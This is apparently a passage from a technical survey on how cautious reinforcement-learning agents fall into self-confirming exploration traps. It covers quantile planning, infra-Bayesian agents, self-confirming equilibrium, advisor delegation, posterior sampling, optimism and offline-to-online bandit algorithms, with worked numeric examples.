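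The quantile applies to value, whereas the exposure measure applies to regret and so counts a missed gain as a loss. The agent has little reason to avoid a test that loses at most 0.5 if it fails, but it does have reason to avoid one that loses 14. Whether caution is sensible or a trap depends on how bad the test can turn out, compared with what the agent gives up by never running it.

A simple formula makes the comparison. Let G be the loss from avoiding the test if it is in fact harmless, and H the loss from running it if it is harmful. A risk-neutral agent should avoid the test if the probability of harm is above

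G / (G + H).

For the irreversible action this is 4/18, or about 22%. For the cheap probe it is 3.1/3.6, or about 86%.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) uses the same ratio in a story about a forager who sees the grass move on the way back to camp. The forager can cross the grass and risk a snakebite, or take a long detour. If the loss is 0 for crossing without a bite, 1 for the detour and 20 for a bite, the detour is better when the probability of a bite is above 1/20.

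The forager doesn't know that probability and learns about it only by crossing, so once it switches to the safe option, it never goes back, like the agent in the two-arm example. De Lara proves that an optimal Bayesian learner with discounted payoffs can make this switch only right after a bite. If bites are rare, the learner also overestimates their probability when it stops crossing.

For example, a forager that ignores the value of information might start with a Beta prior with counts of 1 for bites and 29 for clean crossings (illustrative numbers, not De Lara's). It estimates the risk at 1/30, so it crosses. A bite on the first trip raises the estimate to 2/31, or about 6.5%, and the forager never crosses again. If the true risk is 2%, it then loses an average of 0.6 per trip by not crossing. If the same bite had come after ten clean crossings, the estimate would have been 2/41, just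 under 5%, and the forager would have kept crossing. An optimal learner tolerates more bites before it stops.

A cautious agent's estimates may be too pessimistic, which matters to anyone who uses them as evidence. If the agent stops trying an action after a bad outcome, it keeps the low estimate it had at that point, and nothing it does later will correct that estimate.

### An arm that may cost 1,000

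Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a more radical form of caution in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for some questions. For others, it keeps only a list of possibilities, without probabilities, and picks the action whose worst-case expected value over the list is highest.

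The experiment has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and each arm is equally likely to be the better one. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The worse arm is harmless in both. (The paper calls this a "trap bandit", but the loss is a single bad reward, neither an irreversible state nor a self-confirming trap.)

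The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is safe. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent that do assign a prior probability to a risky world. One is greedy, and the other uses Thompson sampling, drawing an environment at random from its posterior and taking the best action for that environment.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
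|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

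The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the dangerous arm. Each such pull then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the harmless arm's 0.3. A median regret of 9.6 means the agent pulled the dangerous arm once in the run, and 960 means it pulled that arm every round.

In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. This is a self-confirming trap because the worse arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds. Pulling it helps the agent learn which arm gives less reward but never reveals whether the other arm is dangerous.

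The paper's title is true of these risky worlds only when the Bayesian agent has a bad prior. With a prior of 99% on a risky world, the greedy Bayesian does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. By the formula above, a greedy agent that knows which arm is better avoids that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 10% would therefore make much the same choices as the infra-Bayesian one in both kinds of world. The robust rule protects a builder who might mistakenly set the prior below 4%.

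The percentiles also make the Bayesian agents look better than they are in the mostly safe setting. Only one world in a hundred is risky, so the losses in risky worlds lie beyond the 95th percentile. In such a world, a greedy agent with a prior of 1% would pull the dangerous arm about 63 times on average, until the first catastrophe or the end of the run, and lose about 600. This adds about 6 to its average regret across all runs. Its total is still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's 40, so robustness greatly increases average regret when risky worlds really are that rare.

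Another experiment in the paper uses caution that no amount of data can reduce. One arm's chance of reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's is between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process may choose new values in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the arm with the higher minimum, even if the other arm has given more reward for a long time. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because an adversary could be baiting the agent. If the values never change, the agent can lose up to 0.3 per round forever. A builder should therefore reserve this treatment for questions where past data can't help predict the future.

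### Why one quantile level does not fit every decision

With two candidate environments, an agent at the 0.1-quantile avoids a test whenever harm has a probability of at least 10%, however large or small the harm. The next table compares that cutoff with the risk-neutral one in three decisions. The last column shows how heavily an agent would have to weigh harm, relative to missed gains, for 10% to be the right cutoff. (The weight solves G/(G + wH) = 0.1 for w.)

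| Decision | G, loss from avoiding a harmless test | H, loss from running a harmful one | Risk-neutral cutoff | Weight on harm implied by α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | 4 | 14 | 22% | 2.6 |
| Cheap probe | 3.1 | 0.5 | 86% | 56 |
| Arm that may cost 1,000 | 0.4 per pull | 9.6 per pull | 4% | 0.4 |

With this one setting, the agent is moderately cautious about the irreversible action, far too cautious about the probe that risks little, and reckless with the dangerous arm, where it gives harm less than half the weight of an equal missed gain. Suppose the bad state in Song and colleagues' irreversible example has a probability of 5% and a reward of −1,000 per step. The 0.1-quantile then falls on the good outcome, so the agent values the risky action at 9 and takes it, even though the action's expected value is about −441. A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes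 below it are. The conditional value at risk would reflect the loss because it averages over the worst outcomes.

A builder who can estimate G and H for the main decisions can therefore choose the weight w directly and let the cutoff vary between them. The formula covers a single choice between running a test and never running it. If the agent can run a small version of the test first, or stop after a few tries, H is smaller and the case for testing is stronger.

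A quantile level also means something different in one step than in a whole plan. A 0.1-quantile at every step of the Bellman equation does not give 90% confidence in the plan's total value. Song and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives a level that is low enough. For overall confidence 1 − α in an environment with S states, the planner should use

ᾱ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/S)

at each step. For 90% confidence, this is about 2.1% with five states and 0.66% with sixteen.

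The proof considers each state separately under a fixed policy. With probability at least 1 − ᾱ, the true average value of the next state is no lower than the quantile used in the plan. The rows of the table of counts are independent, so this holds in all S states at once with probability at least (1 − ᾱ)^S = 1 − α. In that case, applying the true Bellman equation to the plan's values cannot lower them in any state. Repeating this step cannot lower them either, and they converge to the policy's true values. The plan's value is therefore a lower bound on the true value with probability at least 1 − α.

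Song and colleagues use this bound because maximizing the overall quantile directly is computationally hard in general. But the bound can be far too low, and a lower level makes the agent easier to trap. In the two-arm example, an agent at the 0.1-quantile ignores the unknown arm if the known reward is above 0.1, while an agent at the 0.021-quantile ignores it even when the known reward is only 0.03.

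### Whether more caution always means more traps

Extra caution may not always add traps. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, regret did not move in only one direction as α increased. Economists have studied a simpler version of the question by asking what behavior a learning agent can settle into.

Their main tool is self-confirming equilibrium, which game theorists introduced to describe the steady states of repeated play. Battigalli and Lanzani (2016), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, apply it to a single decision maker. An action and a belief form a self-confirming equilibrium in a given true environment if they meet two conditions:

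1. The action has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
2. The belief gives probability 1 to environments that predict the same distribution of observations as the true one when the agent takes that action.

An agent that knows the truth and acts on it is in a self-confirming equilibrium, so the action in such an equilibrium is not necessarily a mistake. In a problem with one state, a self-confirming trap is a self-confirming equilibrium whose action is suboptimal in the true environment.

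In Battigalli and Lanzani's example, a safe action always pays 2, and a risky one pays either 3 or 0. The agent considers two possibilities for the chance of getting 3, one half and five sixths, so the risky action is worth either 1.5 or 2.5 on average. If the true chance is five sixths, it is an equilibrium for the agent to know this and take the risky action. It is also an equilibrium for the agent to take the safe action while believing that one half is at least as likely as five sixths, because the constant payoff gives it no evidence against that belief. If the true chance is one half, the risky action cannot be part of an equilibrium, because the agent would learn from the results that it is worth only 1.5.

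The equilibria matter because learning agents end up in them. Easley and Kiefer showed that beliefs converge. Battigalli and Lanzani adapt their results to show that an optimal discounting agent's action and belief together converge to a self-confirming equilibrium with probability 1, if a single action is best under the limiting belief. The proof assumes finitely many actions and environments, independent draws from one fixed distribution, a unique optimal strategy, an agent that observes its own payoffs, and a prior that gives the truth a positive probability. Under these conditions, a builder who lists all the equilibria has listed every combination of action and belief that the agent can settle on.

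An agent may dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which environment on its list is the true one. Such an agent rates an action below its average payoff if that payoff varies across the list. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015) found that when agents observe their own payoffs, more aversion to ambiguity can add self-confirming choices but never remove any. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) builds on this result.

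An agent that has taken an action for a long time knows its average reward, which is the same in every environment that fits the data. Aversion to ambiguity therefore leaves that action's rating unchanged and can only lower the ratings of the others. If the familiar action was already the best choice, it stays the best choice.

Aversion to ambiguity can add a trap. Suppose a safe action pays 0.4, one bet pays 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, and another bet pays the reverse. For a risk-neutral agent, at least one bet is always worth 0.5 or more, so the safe action is never the best choice. An agent averse to ambiguity might average the square roots of the payoffs and then square the result. At even odds, it values each bet at only 0.25, so it takes the safe action, which is wrong in both environments, and learns nothing.

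Formenti extends the result to any way of rating actions that values a guaranteed payoff at exactly that payoff and never rates an action lower because its payoffs are higher. The α-quantile meets both conditions, so in one-state problems with observed payoffs, lowering α can never remove a self-confirming choice. The theorem covers where agents can settle, but not how likely they are to settle there. While the familiar action's own payoff is still uncertain, caution lowers its rating too and may lead the agent to try another action.

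The result fails once the agent also suspects that none of the environments on its list is correct. Formenti models this distrust by letting the agent consider distortions of its best estimate. For each distortion, the agent adds the action's expected payoff to a penalty that grows with the size of the distortion, and it rates the action by the lowest total. A smaller penalty means more distrust.

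In Formenti's counterexample, one action pays 1 if an opponent plays Left and 0 if the opponent plays Right. Another pays 0.5 either way. The opponent always plays Left, and the agent sees this every time. The penalty is λ times the squared change in the probability of Left. If the agent imagines that Left has probability p, the payoff-dependent action gets

p + λ(1 − p)².

With λ = 1, the lowest value of this expression is 0.75, at p = 0.5, so the agent takes the action that yields 1. With λ below 0.5, the lowest value is λ, at p = 0, and the agent switches to the constant 0.5. This greater distrust removes a self-confirming choice. Familiarity no longer keeps an action's rating from falling, because the agent doubts even a frequency it has observed many times.

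In this counterexample, distrust did harm because it made the agent give up the right choice. Distrust can also free an agent from a trap, as a variant based on the same definitions shows. A familiar action gives a reward of 1 in 60% of rounds. An untried action gives a constant reward of either 0.5 or 0.9. The agent is sure that this reward is 0.5, but it is really 0.9. With λ = 5, the agent rates the familiar action at 0.55 and stays with it forever. With λ = 1, it rates the familiar action at 0.35, so it switches and discovers the reward of 0.9. Distrust most lowers the rating of the action that depends most on a doubtful estimate, and sometimes the agent is stuck on that action.

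Formenti restores the original result by assuming that, when the agent evaluates an action, it considers only distortions that would produce the same observations as its estimate if it took that action. If the agent observes its payoffs, these distortions cannot change the action's expected payoff, so the distrust has no effect and only aversion to ambiguity remains. As Formenti acknowledges, this agent no longer fears the kind of error the model was meant to capture.

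How cautious a builder should make the agent depends on what the agent is cautious about. Making it more cautious about which listed environment is true never removes a resting point in the one-state setting. More caution about the list itself may add or remove one, so the builder has to check each case.

### The danger of an agent that tries everything

Making an agent certain to escape every trap that caution causes has a drawback, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider strongly asymptotically optimal agents, for which the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still achievable must shrink to zero. This is stricter than the standard that AIXI fails, which requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

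Because the standard considers only what is "still achievable", nothing more counts against an agent once it is in an irreversible state with no reward. The same is true of Song and colleagues' measure of regret. The standard therefore penalizes an agent for missing an opportunity forever but not for destroying one.

Cohen and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognizable situations in which some fixed course of action would cause it with at least some fixed positive probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer gets such opportunities. Incapacitation in this sense is harmless for a chess program, since no move could destroy it in the first place, but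 an agent in the physical world that couldn't damage itself would be severely limited in what it could do.

The argument reverses the one Orseau used against AIXI. If the agent gave up a course of action for good, it would fail in a computable environment that starts to reward that action only afterwards. So it has to try everything infinitely often to keep its guarantee. If each try has even a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of destruction is 63% after 1,000 tries and 99.995% after 10,000.

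The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum, because an agent that already gets nearly the highest possible reward has no reason to explore. Cohen and colleagues note that even without this assumption, their conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp, the agent with added phases of exploration.

The theorem covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance and that have unlimited time, so it does not show that all exploration is unwise. A builder who knows that certain actions are pointless or deadly can exclude them, and an agent that runs for 1,000 steps may stop before it tries anything dangerous. The theorem rules out a general-purpose agent that is guaranteed both to escape every self-confirming trap and to avoid every irreversible state that it repeatedly has the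 chance to enter.

### Asking an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-line example of the same conflict. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and action b leads to an irreversible state with no reward. In the other, the roles are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both, because the agent can tell them apart only by risking the irreversible state, so it needs information from another source.

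In Kosoy's setting, it comes from an advisor. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor's action affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it, and the agent observes both the action and the result.

In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-run value and must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane. Delegating all the time is not a solution, because an ε-sane advisor can still perform badly. In a bandit problem, where no action does permanent damage, an advisor that picks arms at random is ε-sane if ε is small enough.

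The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. Kosoy's algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random from the current belief.
2. At each step, find the best action under that hypothesis.
3. Take the action if, under every hypothesis still in play, the advisor might take it too. A sane advisor never takes a ruinous action, so the action is then safe whichever hypothesis is true.
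4. Otherwise, delegate.
5. Update the belief after every step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If this removes the hypothesis drawn for the interval, take only actions that pass the test in step 3 until the interval ends, and delegate if there are none.

In the irreversible example of Song and colleagues, the agent can learn whether the risky action is safe by delegating to the advisor. Suppose that the advisor takes the risky action 10% of the time under P^G and never under P^B. The agent cannot be sure that the risky action is safe, so it delegates whenever it wants to take that action. Under P^G, the advisor takes the risky action after ten delegations on average, which shows the agent that P^G is true. Under P^B, the advisor always chooses the safe action, and each safe choice slightly lowers the probability the agent assigns to P^G. If that probability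 starts at 90%, it drops below 1% after about 65 delegations, so the agent learns that the risky action is dangerous without anyone having taken it.

Kosoy proves that the agent's regret is less than

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Regret here is on a scale from 0 to 1, A is the number of actions, t reflects how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is an unspecified constant. The bound holds if γ is close enough to 1. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 lengthens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10,000 and lowers the bound on the average loss per step by a factor of about 3.2. The number of delegations grows by only about the same factor, so the advisor handles a smaller share of the steps.

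The bound is too loose to use for planning. It grows with at least the 1.5th power of N. If C and all the other factors are set to 1, the bound is informative only for horizons longer than a million steps with ten hypotheses, or 10¹⁸ steps with 1,000. The actual regret may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that. The analysis also covers only finite lists of finite environments, and the builder has to tune the algorithm to a discount factor fixed in advance.

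The requirements on the advisor are harder to relax. A human expert who makes one ruinous mistake in a thousand is not ε-sane, and the agent would take those mistakes as proof that the actions are safe. An expert with a blind spot violates the other requirement. In the five-state environment, an advisor who always plays safe in s₀ never shows the agent what a probe reveals, so the agent may fall into the same self-confirming trap as the advisor.

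Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that requires less of its advisor but has a weaker guarantee. Mentee leaves all exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to gain more information. Over time, its performance at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible states, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor never tries the best action, Mentee may never find it.

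## Choosing a method that keeps the agent exploring

If the agent can recover from its mistakes, a builder can keep it out of a self-confirming trap without an advisor. The methods differ in which of the trap's three causes they remove: caution, planning that ignores the value of information, or a prior that gives the better environment too little probability. All of them make the agent try actions that a cautious plan based on fixed beliefs would reject, so none is safe by itself where an action can do permanent damage.

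### Caution that relaxes with data

Song and colleagues keep the quantile but change its level as the agent learns. Their Theorem 1 describes what the level does to the estimated value of a policy the agent already follows. Let V_α be the value that the plan gives the policy at quantile level α, V the policy's true value, P its transition matrix and N the number of observed transitions. As N grows,

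√N · (I − γP)(V_α − V)

approaches a normal distribution with mean γ · z_α · σ and standard deviation γσ in each state. I is the identity matrix, and z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is −1.28 for α = 0.1, 0 for 0.5 and 1.28 for 0.9. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, divided by the square root of the share of steps the agent spends in that state.

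In a state with n visits, the quantile therefore shifts the estimated value of the next state by an average of z_α/√n standard deviations. If the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, the standard deviation is 5, so at α = 0.1 the average shift is −0.64 after 100 visits and −0.064 after 10,000. If α is above 0.5, the shift is a bonus instead of a penalty. The Bellman equation adds up these shifts over later states, so with γ = 0.9 the total can be up to nine times as large.

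The level changes the average error but not its spread, which comes from randomness in the data. The theorem also assumes that each state–action pair the policy uses gets a fixed share of the visits, so it doesn't cover actions the agent never tries.

To reach those actions, Song and colleagues set a separate level for each state–action pair at the start of the kth planning period:

α_k(s, a) = max{1 − δ · r_k(s, a) · g_k, floor}, where g_k = ln(2k)/√k.

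Here r_k is the pair's number of visits divided by the average over all pairs, counting an unvisited pair as visited once. The builder chooses the floor and the sensitivity δ. The factor g_k rises until k = 4 and then falls toward zero, so the level for a pair with an average number of visits dips before it climbs. The table shows this for δ = 1 and a floor of 0.1. Its last column is for an environment with 20 pairs, planning periods of ten steps and an agent that has repeated a single pair from the start.

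| Period k | g_k | Level for a pair with average visits | Level for a pair never tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.76 | above 0.999 |

The longer the agent goes without trying a pair, the more optimistic it becomes about that pair. Its initial caution depends heavily on δ. For builders who don't need extra caution early on, Song and colleagues suggest δ = 1/√(SA), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 pairs, δ is 0.22, and the level for an average pair never drops below 0.77. The agent is then optimistic from the first step about every pair except those it visits more than about twice as often as average.

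The full algorithm, AQ-BRMDP, divides the run into "pseudo-episodes" of random length:

1. At the start of a pseudo-episode, add the new transitions to the table of counts.
2. Compute the quantile level for every pair.
3. Solve the Bellman equation with those quantiles, estimating each one from transition rows drawn from the posterior.
4. Follow the resulting policy. After each step, continue with probability γ, and otherwise start a new pseudo-episode.

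With γ = 0.9, a pseudo-episode lasts ten steps on average, so the agent plans about 100 times in 1,000 steps. A pseudo-episode's expected total reward equals the expected discounted reward of an endless run. Drawing the samples and solving the equation for each plan takes the most computation.

Song and colleagues designed the schedule for tables of counts, but we can also work out what it would do in their two examples with two-kernel beliefs. In the five-state environment, the planner probes once the level for the committing action exceeds 1 − μ. With δ = 1 and ten-step pseudo-episodes, that happens in the first pseudo-episode at μ = 0.9, in the third at μ = 0.4 and in the tenth at μ = 0.1. The schedule removes the agent's caution, and once the level is high enough, optimism also makes up for the missing value of information. At μ = 0.1, optimism makes the agent probe even though a risk-neutral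 Bayes-adaptive planner would stay.

In the example with an irreversible action, the same optimism is dangerous. At μ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the agent takes the risky action on its first step, because its starting level of 0.31 is already above the 10% probability of harm. Raising δ to 1.3 delays this only until the second pseudo-episode. Even an agent that assigns a 90% probability to permanent harm takes the action after about 60 steps. The schedule is cautious about poorly known actions only briefly, so a builder should remove potentially ruinous ones beforehand.

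Keeping one policy for a whole pseudo-episode creates another risk. In the five-state environment, the plan that probes also commits in both diagnostic states. If the bad kernel is true, the agent lands in y_B. With probability 0.9 the pseudo-episode then continues, and the agent commits without using what it just learned and stays in the worthless state b forever. The agent avoids this if it replans after any observation that rules out an environment.

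### What the √T bounds cover

Theorem 2 of Song and colleagues bounds the algorithm's expected regret after T steps. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

γ√(SAT · ln(e/(1 − floor)))/(1 − γ)² + δSA√T/(1 − γ)² + SA/(1 − γ)³.

For any pair, the true expected value of the next state lies below the α_k-quantile with posterior probability at least α_k. The relative visit counts average 1, so the probability that this bound fails for at least one pair is at most δ · SA · g_k, which goes to zero. If the bound holds for every pair, the plan's values are at least as high as the true optimal ones, and the regret is at most the amount by which the plan overestimates its own policy's value. That overestimate comes from the pairs the agent visits and shrinks with more visits. The term with δ accounts for the regret that early caution can add.

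A second bound on the losses from exploring, also of order √T, uses the values that a plan at the floor level would assign. By this cautious standard too, the losses grow more slowly than time.

The bounds describe how fast regret can grow, but they are too loose to predict losses. For example, with ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 1 and a floor of 0.1, the explicit version of the first bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about six billion steps.

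Both bounds also average over the prior, so they don't protect against a bad prior. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for each environment separately would be stronger. In the two-arm example with a known reward of 0.3, suppose the agent's prior for the unknown arm is as pessimistic as if it had seen 98 failures and no successes. The arm's 0.999-quantile is then only 0.07. With δ = 1, the schedule needs about 50 billion pseudo-episodes to raise the quantile level enough for the agent to try the arm.

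### Posterior sampling

In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment from its posterior at the start of each episode and follows that environment's best policy until the episode ends. Different draws from the same posterior can lead to different choices, so the agent doesn't have to keep repeating itself, as a trapped agent does.

In the five-state environment, the agent draws the good kernel with probability μ and then probes. Otherwise it stays in s₀ and its belief doesn't change, so the next draw has the same odds. The expected number of episodes before the probe is therefore (1 − μ)/μ, which is 0.11 at μ = 0.9, 1.5 at μ = 0.4 and 9 at μ = 0.1. An action needs only some probability of being the best for the agent to try it, so the method removes both the trap caused by caution and the trap caused by ignoring the value of information.

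The method helps less when the prior is bad. Mohammadi's florist, with 98% of its prior on a nearly flat click curve, would wait about 49 seasons before its first bid, assuming that bidding is optimal under every other curve in the prior. That is better than never bidding, but the wait grows without limit as the prior gets worse. In the five-state environment with ten-step episodes, each episode of waiting adds 31 to the regret if the good kernel is true. At μ = 0.001 the expected wait is 999 episodes, which adds about 31,000 to the regret. Averaged over the prior, the added regret is only about 31, because the good kernel is true in one case out of a thousand.

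In each episode, posterior sampling takes one draw from the posterior and solves one ordinary planning problem. Song and colleagues compare their algorithm with a version of posterior sampling for episodes of H steps, which has Bayesian regret of order H√(SAT). In *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, O'Donoghue (2018) considered posterior sampling practical only for very small problems because it samples repeatedly, although approximations for larger problems already existed.

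A posterior-sampling agent also never runs tests whose only benefit is information. Suppose that in the irreversible example a third action gives a reward of 0.4, leads back to s₀ and reveals which kernel is true. With γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.9, a risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive planner values this test at 8.14 and taking the risk immediately at 7.2, so it runs the test. The posterior-sampling agent plans as if the environment it draws were the true one, so there is nothing to learn from the test, which gives 0.1 less reward than the safe action. It therefore skips the test and takes the risky action in its first episode with probability 0.9.

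### Optimism

An optimistic agent, such as one that uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, ranks actions by the top of their confidence intervals. A poorly known action has a wide interval, so the agent tries it, and the result either confirms the high value or lowers it. This approach removes the agent's caution and uses a bonus for uncertainty in place of the value of information. The intervals have to widen slowly with time, as the results for nearly greedy agents showed.

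O'Donoghue derives the bonus from an attitude to risk. His agent values an uncertain quantity X at

τ · ln E[exp(X/τ)],

where E is the average over the agent's belief and a smaller τ means more appetite for uncertainty. Take the earlier choice between a safe action that pays 0.6 and one that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The uncertain action is worth 0.62 at τ = 1, 0.72 at τ = 0.5 and 0.93 at τ = 0.1, so the agent tries it at all three settings.

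The exponential form is practical because the value of a sum of independent quantities equals the sum of their values, so the agent can still split a plan's value into the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. O'Donoghue's algorithm, K-learning, adds a bonus to each reward, solves one Bellman equation and picks actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. For episodes of length L, its Bayesian regret is at most of order L^(3/2)√(SAT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The builder can choose τ to minimize this bound or change it on a schedule.

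K-learning's guarantee holds on average over a prior. Optimistic methods that build confidence intervals directly from observed frequencies need no prior, and their guarantees hold with high probability in each environment. They are the better choice when the builder doesn't trust the prior, although some need more computation because they must search a set of plausible transition kernels for the most favorable one.

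An optimistic agent spends time on every action that might be good, including many that turn out to be useless. It also takes an irreversible action without first running a purely informative test, because the action is harmless in the best environment it considers plausible.

Two similar-sounding methods offer weaker guarantees. Many deep reinforcement-learning systems reward the policy for being random, which keeps it from settling too early, but O'Donoghue notes that this has no regret guarantee. Other algorithms are guaranteed to perform nearly optimally after a limited number of steps, but many of them then stop learning, so a small loss per step can continue forever and make regret grow linearly.

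### Bayes-adaptive planning

Bayes-adaptive planning gives information its full value, so it is the only method here that would run the test in the irreversible example for the right reason. It removes the second cause of traps, but a cautious goal or a bad prior can still trap the agent, so it doesn't guarantee sublinear regret.

The number of beliefs the planner has to consider grows quickly. Two arms with two outcomes each can produce 176,851 different tables of counts after 100 pulls, and ten such arms can produce about 5 × 10²¹. The Gittins index is a shortcut for independent arms with discounted rewards. It scores each arm using only that arm's data, and always pulling the arm with the highest score is optimal.

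For environments with many states, some approximations add a bonus for uncertainty and come close to the optimal Bayesian policy. O'Donoghue points out that coming close to that policy is a weaker goal than coming close to the best policy for the true environment.

### Forced exploration

The simplest remedy is to have the agent occasionally take a random action, whatever it believes. This works against all three causes, including a prior too pessimistic for the other methods to overcome in a reasonable time. If the agent in the five-state environment chooses between its two actions with equal probability in one step out of ten, it probes after 20 steps on average, whether μ is 0.9 or 0.001.

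How much reward the agent loses by acting at random depends on how the rate of random actions changes over time. In the two-arm example with θ = 0.9 and a known reward of 0.3, an agent that acts at random in one round out of ten picks the worse arm 5% of the time and loses an average of 0.03 per round. That is a twentieth of what it would lose in the trap, but its regret still grows linearly. If the agent instead acts at random with probability 1/t in round t, it does so about 7 times in the first 1,000 rounds and 14 times in the first million. The number of random actions keeps growing, so the agent never abandons an arm for good. With probability 1/t², the expected number of random actions over the entire run is only about 1.6, and the agent may settle on the wrong arm.

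Random actions are a poor way to reach distant rewards. If the agent must choose the unfavored action five times in a row, and has a 5% chance of choosing it each time, the chance of completing the sequence is about 3 in 10 million. Posterior sampling and optimism do better because the agent follows a consistent plan toward the uncertain part of the environment.

Random exploration also ignores what the agent has already learned. Under the bad kernel, an agent that has probed and is playing safe in y_B knows that committing would be ruinous. If it explores at random on one step in ten, it will still commit by accident after 20 steps on average.

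Forced exploration also produces data for evaluating policies other than the agent's own. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that applications with one decision per episode often include a little uniform randomness for this purpose. An analyst can then estimate how a different policy would have done by giving more weight to the episodes where the logged action matches the new policy. This doesn't work for a policy that takes actions the logging policy never took, however much data there is.

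With two actions and a 10% rate of random choice, the weight on one decision can reach 20. Over five decisions it can reach 3.2 million, and the analyst needs proportionally more data. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Methods that estimate the value of each state can avoid it, but they still need data on the states the new policy would reach and the actions it would take there.

### From logged data to live learning

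Many agents start from such logs. Jiang and Xie give clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as examples of settings where people are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build and early mistakes are serious. Caution is sensible while the agent can only study the logs, because it can't check a doubtful estimate. Once the agent can act, the same caution can trap it by keeping it from trying the actions that would correct the estimate.

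*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this transition from offline data to online learning for bandits. It compares UCB with its cautious counterpart, the lower confidence bound (LCB) algorithm, which takes the arm with the highest lower bound. Against the best arm, LCB's worst-case regret after T rounds is of order T/√m, where m is the number of logged rewards for the least-tested arm. The proof uses a self-confirming trap in which the least-tested arm is the best one, the others always give the same reward, and LCB never chooses the best arm if it doesn't do so in the first round. With K arms, UCB's worst-case regret over a long run is only of order √(KT).

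LCB has the advantage over UCB when the benchmark is the average reward of the logging policy, the policy that produced the logs. Suppose nearly all of 10,000 logged rewards come from one arm and only one round remains. LCB's worst-case shortfall against the logging policy is then of order 0.01. UCB may use that round to try an arm with almost no data, even though there is no later round in which to use the result.

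Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm plays UCB when it can afford to and LCB otherwise. It sets a benchmark slightly below the lower bound of the arm that LCB would choose at the start. The difference is a margin that every LCB round is expected to earn. The exploration budget in each round is the sum of

- the guaranteed surplus or deficit, relative to the benchmark, of all UCB rounds so far,
- the same figure for the UCB arm the agent is about to pull, and
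- the margin, multiplied by the number of LCB rounds so far plus the rounds that remain.

If the total is positive, the agent pulls the UCB arm. Suppose the familiar arm has a lower bound of 0.5 and the margin is 0.05, so the benchmark is 0.45. A barely tested arm has a lower bound of 0. With a horizon of 10 rounds, the total in the first round is 0.05 × 9 − 0.45 = 0, so the agent doesn't explore. With 100 rounds the total is 4.5, and the agent can pull the barely tested arm nine times even if that arm's lower bound stays at 0. If the horizon is unknown, the algorithm assumes 2 rounds and doubles the assumed horizon each time the agent reaches it. In this example, the agent would first explore in round 9, when the assumed horizon becomes 16.

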